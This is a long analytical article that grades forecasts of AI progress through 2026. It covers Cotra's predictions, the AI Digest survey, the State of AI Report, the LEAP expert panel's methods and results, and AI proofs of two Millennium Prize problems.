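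The mathematics paper was harder to judge because of how Cotra had worded the task. By August AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples, but several people told Cotra that the agents could not explain their results well enough to write the paper unaided. She counted the task as done "in spirit" because she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics. Todd notes that by October AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, so only the quality of the writing could still be in doubt.

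Cotra concluded that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. A simple count also puts AI ahead of her forecast. AI had managed four of the ten tasks, if "probably" and "arguably" count as done. Her probabilities implied about three by that date if each task was equally likely to be achieved on any day of the year, and fewer if she expected more of them late in the year, as AI improved. But a lead of about one task is weak evidence when two of the four verdicts are doubtful, so the 30% to 50% estimate is mostly an impression.

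Cotra's final grade depends heavily on two doubtful cases, the birthday party and the four-minute video. If the August verdicts stand at the end of December, her average Brier score will be 0.22, barely better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. If AI also manages both of those tasks, her score will be 0.10. Claude Fable, one of two AI models that helped with the grading, judged that an AI had probably organised a party somewhere without anyone reporting it. The other, OpenAI's Sol, disagreed, and Cotra leaned towards Sol's answer. She also warned that she had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI.

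### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Cotra came third among the 421 people who took AI Digest's online *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*. Epoch AI analysed the results with the survey's organisers. The respondents were not representative of the public. Most found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, and nearly three-quarters reported some experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

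| Question | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; 1 is an expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
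| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The median benchmark forecasts were good on the whole, but the one for Cybench was much too low. Some respondents thought companies would hesitate to publish high hacking scores, and others judged the test hard without looking at the trend in scores. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high. Respondents expected 88%, which was close to the highest achievable score, since all the models Epoch AI had ever run on the test had together solved 87% of its problems.

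Some forecasts were easier to make than others because OpenAI announced a model called o3 while the survey was open. That raised the best SWE-bench score to 72% and the best FrontierMath score to 24%, so people who answered late knew much more. The OSWorld test also changed in July 2025, when its maintainers revised most of its tasks. The RE-Bench result came from a model that had attempted only five of the seven problems, and stronger models might have scored higher.

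Revenue was the biggest surprise, growing about 4.8-fold from about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. The median forecast was $16 billion, 3.4 times the survey's starting figure, which was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. With the correct starting figure, 3.4-fold growth would have given $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains about 40% of the error. Underestimating growth explains the rest. Cotra also underestimated revenue, forecasting $17 billion, but overestimated most of the benchmark scores, which reverses forecasters' usual pattern of error.

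Respondents who gave 80% intervals were well calibrated on the benchmarks, where on average 81% of their intervals contained the result. For revenue, only 58% of intervals did.

Another four questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% on every question would have earned. The fourth question, about persuasion, couldn't be scored because OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, which is a risk for any forecast that relies on a company's own ratings.

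People who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same on the benchmark questions as people who expected them later, and the difference was small enough to be chance. The two groups can predict next year's test scores about equally well and still disagree about what those scores mean, so a good record on one-year benchmark questions is weak evidence of whose date for AGI is right. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* introduced the 2026 edition, which added questions on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a kind of work.

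### The State of AI Report's record

The State of AI Report (2026) has a longer record. Since 2018, this annual review of the field has ended with predictions for the next twelve months, and each new edition grades the previous year's. Of 69 graded predictions, the authors counted 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses, which gives a score of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. The latest graded batch had the lowest share of hits, with two hits, five partial hits and three misses.

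The predictions carry no probabilities, so it is hard to tell whether 48% is a good score. The authors argue that a coin flip is the wrong comparison, since most of their predictions concern unusual events. Some do, but others were safe, such as the correct prediction that no self-driving company would drive more than 15 million miles in 2019. Waymo, the leader, drove about 1.5 million. For the latest ten predictions, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* (2025) GPT-5 Pro's estimate that about 3.1 would come true. The batch scored below that estimate if only its two hits count, and above it, at 4.5, with half credit included.

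State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists every prediction with the report's own verdict, and some of those marked correct look generously graded when checked against their wording. One prediction from 2021 was that a small model would match the best score on an image-recognition test with a tenth of the parameters. The model counted as fulfilling it had about a fifth of the parameters and fell slightly short of the score. One of the two latest predictions marked correct was that "a major AI lab" would return to releasing its best models openly to win over the US government. The main evidence was releases by Poolside, a small developer, and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mowshowitz, who had given this prediction a 15% chance, would have counted at most five companies as major labs and thought Elon Musk's xAI was the only realistic candidate.

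The authors have also graded themselves strictly, giving their 2024 predictions five out of ten when Mowshowitz and another reader thought they could have claimed seven. They promise never to edit a prediction after publication, but their scorecard lists one exception. In 2023 they predicted that a large AI company would acquire a certain kind of chip company. In the next edition they broadened this to "acquires or builds", and they graded it a hit.

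Some missed forecasts were still informative because they set numerical thresholds. One forecast was that a major retailer would make more than 5% of its online sales through AI agents and that advertising spending on such agents would reach $5 billion. Neither happened, but one start-up's founder reported about $1 billion a year in transactions through its agent, so AI shopping exists but is still small.

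### "AGI 2027"

The 2026 edition made nine predictions for the following year. Eight describe events, such as a US state passing a law that makes businesses accept cancellations from customers' AI agents. The ninth is "AGI 2027", with no definition. In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), Jason Lee (2026) rated four of the eight easy to grade from public records, two moderately hard and two hard, and considered "AGI 2027" impossible to grade.

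Lee defends the report by arguing that the prediction may be meant as a flourish, since 2027 brings the tenth edition, and that any choice of definition would have largely decided whether the prediction came true. The second point is true, but it is a reason to choose a definition. By the loose standard behind OpenAI's "AGI era", the prediction came true before publication. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts use a much stricter definition, and their median forecast is 2050.

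Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, made the opposite prediction just as briefly in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, writing that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. By his own count, 16 of his 17 confident predictions for 2025 were correct. At the end of 2027, he and the State of AI Report could each claim to have been right. The result could also be hard to score, like the report's 2018 prediction that deep learning would "continue to dominate the discussion". The report later called that prediction partly right but admitted that it was unclear how to evaluate it.

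Nathan Benaich, who edits the State of AI Report, founded its publisher, Air Street Capital, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Benaich (2026) discloses this in *The State of AI Report 2026* and names four of his own investments while explaining why he is optimistic about robotics. An investor in AI gains financially when people expect rapid progress, which could bias both the choice of predictions and the grades. The mixed record shows no strong sign of this bias, and he published the misses. The conflict of interest matters most for a prediction like "AGI 2027", where no written rule constrains the grade.

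### Todd's comparison of forecasters

Todd compared forecasts from several groups, covering about 18 months, and concluded that almost everyone underestimated how fast AI would progress. The public and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments) were furthest off, and AI experts did somewhat better. He found that only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. In his view, someone who took the leaders' six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

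Much of his evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which he joined in August 2025. He forecast that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competition programming, would be 23% by the end of 2026. His forecast was well above the average in every group, but the best score had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed that level by July.

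An earlier tournament supports part of his ranking. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 questions that had come due, and it reports that superforecasters underestimated AI progress on several benchmarks more than specialists did. On the 80% time horizon, however, the groups' forecasts were similar, and superforecasters underestimated progress no more than experts did. In the panel's spring 2026 survey, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. METR measured just over three hours before the survey closed, and all three forecasts were too low.

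The headline result also depends on which questions Todd chose. Most are about benchmark scores and revenue, which both grew unusually fast. He acknowledges that forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic growth by now. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast was too high for public concern and for SWE-bench Verified. Progress was also slower than the AI 2027 scenario predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated it at about 65% of the scenario's pace, later revised to 75%. If Naam is right that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of real tasks AI can complete, people who expected slow progress on ordinary work may have been less wrong than their benchmark forecasts suggest.

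The misses on benchmarks are correlated. A model that improves at competition programming usually improves at mathematics and long software tasks too, because the same advances in training help with all three. Todd attributes his slow forecasts mainly to often choosing a figure halfway between the fast trend and the slow one, because in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Anyone who made that choice would have missed on every benchmark. The benchmark questions are therefore closer to one test of a forecaster than to several, and revenue is a second test that is only partly independent of the first.

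Todd's verdict on company leaders is the weakest part. They mostly make predictions in interviews and essays, so the result depends on which statements someone picks. His rule also allows a prediction to take up to three times as long as stated, so predictions will rarely fail. In March 2025, for example, Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027, according to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* The end of 2026 was 21 months away, so the rule gives that prediction until mid-2030.

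AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which collects the "loudest" predictions about AI, gives a much harsher result. By August the website had settled five predictions and marked four of them as missed, including Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five is a very small sample, and picking loud predictions favours extravagant ones.

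Todd graded his own forecasts along with everyone else's. He had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, and the finding that most people underestimated AI supports that argument. He reports his failures, including giving only a 7% chance that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027. Other people can check the panel's medians, so his involvement matters more for the choice of questions and the generous rule for company leaders. His median forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies' annualised revenue at the end of 2026, about twice Cotra's, may turn out too high.

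## An expert panel's forecasts for 2030

Much of Todd's evidence came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. The institute surveys the panel about once a month and plans to continue for at least three years. Many of the questions will be settled at the end of 2030. These cover both what AI can do and how much people use it, and some early results are available for each.

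### The panel and its scoring

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first three surveys. The respondents were 339 experts (119 in AI policy, 76 in computer science, 76 in the AI industry and 68 in economics), 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. The institute looked for experts policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited professors and technical staff at leading AI companies.

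Only 280 of the about 4,000 experts on the institute's lists completed a survey. Other participants joined on a colleague's recommendation. Of the respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about risks from AI, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at a top AI lab, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for both differences, and the main results barely changed. Weighting can't correct for traits that nobody recorded, such as how interested someone already was in forecasting AI.

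Each survey has five or six questions and takes the median expert 44 minutes. Experts earn about $167 a time and can win prizes for accuracy and for well-argued explanations. When the question is about a quantity, panellists usually give a median and their 25th and 75th percentiles. If $q$ is a panellist's 25th percentile and $x$ is the outcome, her penalty is

$$\begin{cases} 0.25\,(x-q) & \text{if } x \ge q \\ 0.75\,(q-x) & \text{if } x < q \end{cases}$$

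Her penalty is 0.75 if the outcome is three points above $q$ and 2.25 if it is three points below, so she minimizes her expected penalty by giving a figure she is 75% sure the outcome will exceed. For the 75th percentile, the two penalties swap.

Most questions name a source for the answer and a back-up in case that source fails. The back-up is usually a group of at least three outside experts, but for a few questions it is the panel's own estimate on the day the question is settled. Despite careful drafting, respondents read a question about AI in school lessons in opposite ways, so the institute dropped it.

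### The main forecasts

| Quantity | Level when the panel answered | Experts' median for 2030 | Public's median for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US work hours in which people use generative AI | 2% (later revised to 4.1%) | 18% | 10% |
| US ride-hailing trips in driverless vehicles | 0.27% | 20% | 12% |
| Best score on FrontierMath's easier tiers | 19% | 75% | 50% |
| Physics papers with AI terms in the abstract | 3% (in 2022) | 32% | 27% |
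| Medical papers with AI terms in the abstract | 3% (in 2022) | 37% | 30% |

The FrontierMath forecast was far too low. The best score had reached 94% by September 2026, but only 23% of the experts had expected even 90% by the end of 2030. The panel also made forecasts about AI's share of US electricity and AI solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics.

The experts' median forecast for AI companions was that 15% of American adults will use one at least daily by 2030, and 30% by 2040. The starting point was 6%, from a July 2025 poll by the AP-NORC research centre. Reaching 15% would take growth of about 18% a year, which is modest next to the other forecasts. But the poll relies on people's descriptions of their own behaviour, and its definition includes emotional support and social interaction as well as simulated relationships. Someone who asks a chatbot every night how to handle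 a difficult boss might answer either way. A small change in the poll's wording could change the figure by as much as a year or two of real growth would.

The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the 68 forecasts that Murphy and colleagues compared. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, and expected less progress where they didn't. The experts' forecasts differed little by profession. Comparisons between professions were statistically significant 7.8% of the time, when chance alone would give about 5%. Economists on the panel were not noticeably more sceptical than people who work in the AI industry, although with about 70 people in each group, the survey could have missed a moderate gap.

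The 18% figure for work hours doesn't show how much the experts disagreed or how unsure they were of their own answers. A quarter of them had a median of 9% or less, and another quarter had 30% or more. The typical expert's middle range ran from 9% to 28%. Across all the questions, about half of the total variation comes from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty.

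### AI-assisted work hours

The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes the figure for work hours, based on a national survey in which people report their own use of generative AI. Its researchers give a range, and LEAP uses the midpoint. If they stop publishing the figure, the institute will pick a similar study, and if there is none, the panel will estimate the answer.

The institute told panellists that the share was 2.0% in September 2024, but that baseline came from an early version of the St. Louis paper. The same question text also included a newer range of 1.3% to 5.4%, whose midpoint is 3.4%. A later version of the paper gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6% for November 2024, and Murphy and colleagues now use its midpoint of 4.1%.

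According to Todd, most forecasters expected AI use to reach about 4% by the end of 2025, and it reached 5.7%. The baseline explains this miss better than a general tendency to underestimate AI. For anyone who relied on the 2.0% figure, a forecast of 4% meant that use would double. Measured from 4.1%, use actually grew by 39% in about 13 months. If the panel had started from 4.1% and still expected a doubling, it would have forecast about 8%, which is too high. The forecasters therefore seem to have underestimated the level of AI use while overestimating its growth.

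To get from 5.7% to 18% in five years, the share has to grow by 26% a year. At that rate, it would be about 7% at the end of 2026, 9% at the end of 2027 and 14% at the end of 2029. The recent pace of about 35% a year would bring it to 26% by the end of 2030. If the share instead rises by the same 1.5 percentage points every year, it will reach only 13%. The experts' forecast is therefore consistent with growth slowing somewhat but not leveling off. Todd's own forecast of 12% by the end of 2027 requires growth of 45% a year, which is faster than the recent pace.

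The 2024 range was five points wide, three times as large as the rise since then. Using the same survey each time should make the change more reliable than the level, unless the researchers revise their method again. Checking the forecast in 2031 will require knowing which version of the series it refers to.

The measure also misses work that AI does alone, because an hour counts only if a person works with AI during it. An agent that writes software while its owner sleeps adds no hours, and if AI replaces a worker completely, that worker's hours disappear from the survey. When LEAP wrote the question in 2025, most people used AI by typing into a chatbot, and the share of hours was a sensible way to measure that use. In 2030 the share could be below 18% even if AI is doing far more work than the panel imagined.

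### Driverless ride-hailing

LEAP also asked what share of US ride-hailing trips driverless vehicles will provide in 2027 and 2030. To count, a vehicle must meet Level 4 of the industry's automation scale, which means it needs no human help while its automated system is on, though it may work only in certain places or conditions. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, was the only US firm offering such rides when the panel answered.

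Nobody publishes an official figure for the share, so the institute estimated it. Waymo reported more than 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025, or about 36,000 a day. The institute estimated the whole US market at about 13.6 million rides a day, which gives a share of 0.27%. The table shows what each group's forecast would require if the market stayed the same size.

| Group | Median for 2030 | Driverless rides a week | Doubling time needed from April 2025 |
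|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20% | 19 million | 11 months |
| Public | 12% | 11 million | 12 months |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 8 million | 14 months |

The experts' forecast is two and a half times the superforecasters', but the doubling times differ by only three months. One expert who gave a high forecast noted that Waymo was more than doubling its rides every year, so more than five years of that growth would lead to roughly 20%. Experts with low forecasts argued that the technology needs separate tuning for each city, sometimes for individual junctions, and that success in Phoenix doesn't carry over easily to Boston. Driverless services would give about 890,000 rides a week in December 2026 if they grew steadily toward the experts' forecast, or about 680,000 if they grew steadily toward the superforecasters'.

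The experts' 2027 forecast is much harder to meet. Murphy and colleagues pooled the experts' answers and got a median of 7% for 2027, or nearly seven million rides a week. To reach that by the end of 2027, weekly rides would have to double about every seven months from April 2025. The panel could easily be too optimistic about 2027 and still be right about 2030.

In 2010 the journalist Timothy Lee and his friend Ryan Avent made a bet about the future of autonomous vehicles, which Lee won when it came due in March 2026. A year earlier, Waymo was giving a quarter of a million paid rides a week but had less than 0.3% of the market, so a bet that driverless taxis would "exist" would have won and a bet that they would be "common" would have lost. LEAP's question avoids this ambiguity by specifying a share of trips, although the judges will have to piece the total together from companies' financial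 reports.

### Two capability forecasts that AI beat early

LEAP's questions about test scores have gone out of date much faster. In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, the competition-programming test that Todd also misjudged. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the experts' median forecasts as 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, reaching the 2030 forecast about five years early.

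This miss is a little less dramatic because the test set had only 15 problems. A forecast of 14% amounted to about two of them, and solving a few more was enough to reach the 2030 figure. A reader commented on the institute's post that the four best earlier models had solved one problem each, and three different problems in total. GPT-5.2 solved five. But Todd gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 53%, so the forecast was badly wrong even allowing for luck. The forecasters also disagreed widely, and a quarter of the superforecasters had expected at least 60% by 2030.

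The panel's forecast for METR's 80% time horizon went out of date within weeks. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, METR published an estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, close to the 3.4 hours the panel expected by December. (Todd dates the result to April.) The forecast implied a doubling time of about seven months, which is METR's old long-run trend, so the experts were in effect predicting that the faster progress of the previous two years would not last.

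They were similarly cautious about longer tasks. The median expert gave a 50% chance that AI will manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the public 2037. Eight hours is about 1.4 doublings above the level METR measured in May 2026. Even at the old pace of one doubling every seven months, AI would reach it around February 2027. At the recent pace of one every 3.6 months, it would do so by about October 2026.

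These misses differ from the result on work hours because a test score rises as soon as a company releases a better model, while the work-hours figure rises only when millions of people change how they do their jobs. A forecaster who reacted to the benchmark results by doubling all her forecasts for 2030 would probably improve those about tests but worsen those about how much people use AI.

### The "rapid progress" question

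The broadest and hardest to interpret question in the first survey was about the overall speed of AI progress by the end of 2030. The institute described three scenarios in detail. In the slow one, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take up to five days. In the rapid one, no human freelancer can outperform it, and it can also do years of research in days, weeks or months and write a novel worthy of a Pulitzer Prize.

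The institute asked panellists what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030, not how likely each scenario was. The experts' average answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. But the first version of the white paper reported that the average expert saw a 23% *chance* of rapid progress, which is a different claim. Vote share and chance of winning differ in the same way, since a candidate whom pollsters expect to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

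titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a probability $p$. She expects a share $a$ of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and a share $b$ to choose it anyway if it doesn't. The share she should expect is

$$s = p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

With figures from one of titotal's examples, where $p$ is 23%, $a$ is 90% and $b$ is 20%, the answer is 36%. With the same $a$ and $b$, someone who answered 23% would be giving rapid progress only a 4% chance. The institute scores answers like this by squared error, so the best answer in the first case is the average of the possible outcomes, 36%. If it scored them by absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, because the first panellist thinks progress probably won't be rapid.

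Few people work through this in the middle of a survey. The question was three and a half pages long, nearly all of it about the scenarios, and didn't end with a reminder of what panellists were meant to estimate. titotal suspects that many gave their own probability of rapid progress instead, and one superforecaster, David Mathers, said he had. The institute's own report had confused the two, so respondents very likely did too.

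Yarrow Bouchard first spotted the problem, and the institute corrected the text after Bouchard and titotal raised it. The text now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, one of the report's senior researchers, defended the format, arguing that the institute can count votes in 2030 but nobody can score a plain opinion about how fast AI will progress. He also argued that the mistake doesn't greatly affect the report's main findings, and titotal agrees that it doesn't invalidate the rest of the report.

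The correction fixed the description, but the panellists had already answered. The 23% probably mixes forecasts of the panel's vote with estimates of the scenario's probability, and nobody can separate them now, so it's safest not to quote the number as either. titotal suggests asking panellists directly how likely each scenario is, then adding a question about the panel's vote that the institute can score. This would have made a long survey slightly longer but avoided the problem.

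Bouchard also objects to the scenarios themselves. Even the slow one includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, while Metaculus users put the arrival of a reliable household robot in mid-2032. Respondents had no option below "slow", so someone who expected very little progress had to choose a scenario they found implausible. The slow scenario also underestimates some progress. In it, AI rarely solves difficult problems in new ways, but by late 2026 AI had already done so many times in mathematics. A panellist in 2030 may find that progress in mathematics matches one scenario and progress in household robots matches another, and will still have to choose one.

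For *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the Forecasting Research Institute instead asked panellists in summer 2026 what would happen if progress were slow or rapid, so they no longer had to guess how others would vote. Experts and superforecasters expected American chatbot users to want an average of about $450 to give up AI for a month in 2026, and $1,500 by 2030 if progress is rapid. But the institute can grade only the forecasts for the scenario that comes true, and someone will still have to decide which one that was.

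A later survey also led to a dispute over a summary. According to the institute's summary, the median superforecaster expects AI to beat top human forecasters on one benchmark by 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the full report gives a very different account. The company supplied LEAP's superforecasters and has a commercial interest in how they compare with AI, but its complaint is another reason to check LEAP's headline numbers against the question text.

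### The panel's forecast of AGI

The spring 2026 survey included a question about AGI, with a definition that the Forecasting Research Institute published in June. An AGI system must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job. AGI is considered to have arrived when more than half of the panel agrees that such a system exists.

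This test is strict because AI could surpass nearly all lawyers, programmers and accountants and still fail it because of a single occupation. A footnote to the institute's post gives a different definition, under which AI must beat *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, with no limit on cost. Forecasts based on the two definitions could easily differ by years, so anyone who quotes the forecast should say which definition they mean.

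The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100. Assuming that it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. Newspapers would naturally report the experts' forecast as "AGI by 2050", but the date leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't arrive this century. Multiplying the figures gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The year in which it becomes more likely than not is therefore in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because the medians may come from different experts.)

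The experts are again forecasting what the panel will say. An expert who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks her colleagues will take five years to acknowledge it should answer 2045. This delay is probably small compared with the 26 years between the 25% and 75% dates.

The institute repeated its first survey's question about how important AI will have been by 2040. Panellists assigned probabilities to the levels of a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity is at level 8 ("of the century"), and agriculture is at level 9 ("of the millennium"). Level 10 is for events comparable to the rise of humans. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely changed.

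Between the two surveys, the share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level grew from 38% to 53%, and most of the movement was towards that middle view. The chance that the experts as a whole gave to level 9 or above rose from 32% to 35%. Three-quarters of the participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer, and 11% lowered theirs by more than that. Most panellists changed their view of AI's importance in 2040 only slightly, even though the nine months included the jump in LiveCodeBench Pro scores and much faster progress on FrontierMath than the panel had expected.

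## Solving a famous open problem in mathematics

The LEAP panel also forecast when AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems. These are seven unsolved problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000 as the most important in mathematics, offering $1 million for each. By the start of 2026 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. The other six looked like a clear milestone for AI, because a proof is either right or wrong and no model could have memorised the answer. AI solved one in September 2026 and another in November, though most forecasters had expected a long wait.

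### The forecasts

Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would first solve a problem of this kind in about 2054. Todd's own estimate was a 7% chance by December 2027. LEAP's experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2040. According to Murphy and colleagues, a quarter of these experts put the chance above 81% and another quarter put it below 30%. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) is stricter because it required AI to work alone and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. The median forecast among its 17 forecasters was December 2035.

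A few people expected faster progress. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half away from solving a Millennium problem. That July, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted rapid progress in mathematics, which Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* shows how Dan Mayland, who also works on LEAP, made his forecasts. He read the question as counting a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute recognises the solution. The institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. A solution recognised by the end of 2027 would therefore have to be published by the end of 2025, and he gave a 2% chance of that recognition happening in time.

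For the later dates, Mayland looked at the problems' history. They had been open for roughly 100 years on average, and only one had been solved. He wasn't sure how much weight to give AI's scores on mathematics tests against that record. Hassabis's statement influenced his forecast most, so he had to decide whether Hassabis was serious or exaggerating. Finally, he imagined that his forecast had turned out wrong, and thought he was more likely to have underestimated AI, since DeepMind was already using the technology and it wasn't going to get worse. He settled on 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The median forecast for 2030 was about 20% among both the panel's experts and its superforecasters.

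### Two prize problems in eleven weeks

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. Engineers use them to design aircraft, but nobody knew whether the equations can break down, meaning that the speed of a smoothly moving fluid grows without limit in a finite time. The Clay Institute's description contains four statements, and proving any one of them solves the problem. In two of them, a fluid with no outside force on it always keeps moving smoothly. In the other two, which allow a smooth outside force, the motion can break down.

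OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, proves both breakdown statements. The proof describes a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches, speeding up without limit while its energy stays finite. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on an unreleased model. Staff gave groups of agents different versions of the problem, moved more agents onto Navier–Stokes after a success with a related problem, and passed useful ideas between groups. The agents had a proof after 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. An OpenAI researcher estimated the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).

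The agents built on the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had shown how to construct a breakdown from an infinite series of well-behaved layers, but the outside force in their construction was too rough for the prize problem. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had then spent most of a year using AI to work on closely related problems, and rumours of their progress prompted OpenAI's attempt. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on the pair's drafts, which they had worked on in OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw the work, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products improved its models.

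On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes below a given value can be from a standard estimate. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by no more than about 1.1 million.

Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written in the language. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs. No readable version exists. Romero (2026) recounts in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce one, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty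 of slop".

Four prize problems were still open in early December: P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, and the "mass gap" part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the equations behind particle physics.

### Counting the other results

AI also helped to settle many less famous problems. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been settled in six months. That is more than were settled from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four. Counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

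Raw totals of solved problems are less reliable. *Mathslopapocalypse* (Grossman, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems in October, then retracted three and revised 14 within a day. Totals can also include old solutions. A website that tracks the questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős changed 111 of them from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but Quanta Magazine (2026) notes that mathematicians had solved some of these years earlier. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) suggests counting solutions to problems on lists that already existed, though it calls even this measure crude.

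### When a problem counts as solved

For Navier–Stokes, the date of the milestone depends on the wording:

| Wording | Date |
|---|---|
| AI finds a proof of one of the official statements | 5 September 2026 |
| A computer verifies the proof | 6 September 2026 |
| AI helps to prove that a fluid can break down with no outside force | 20 November 2026 |
| The Clay Institute recognises the solution | At least two years after publication |

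The November entry is a stronger result by Alpöge and Buckmaster, released on the same day as the Riemann proof. OpenAI had solved the prize problem but had not settled what happens to a fluid with no external force acting on it.

The Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before recognising a proof, so one published in a qualifying journal in 2027 could be recognised in 2029 at the earliest. Recognition of the Poincaré proof took seven years from publication, and a similar delay would mean 2034. OpenAI says it won't claim the prize, and the two-year wait won't start unless someone gets a proof published. The Riemann proof may take longer, since a journal can't easily review 17 million lines of code.

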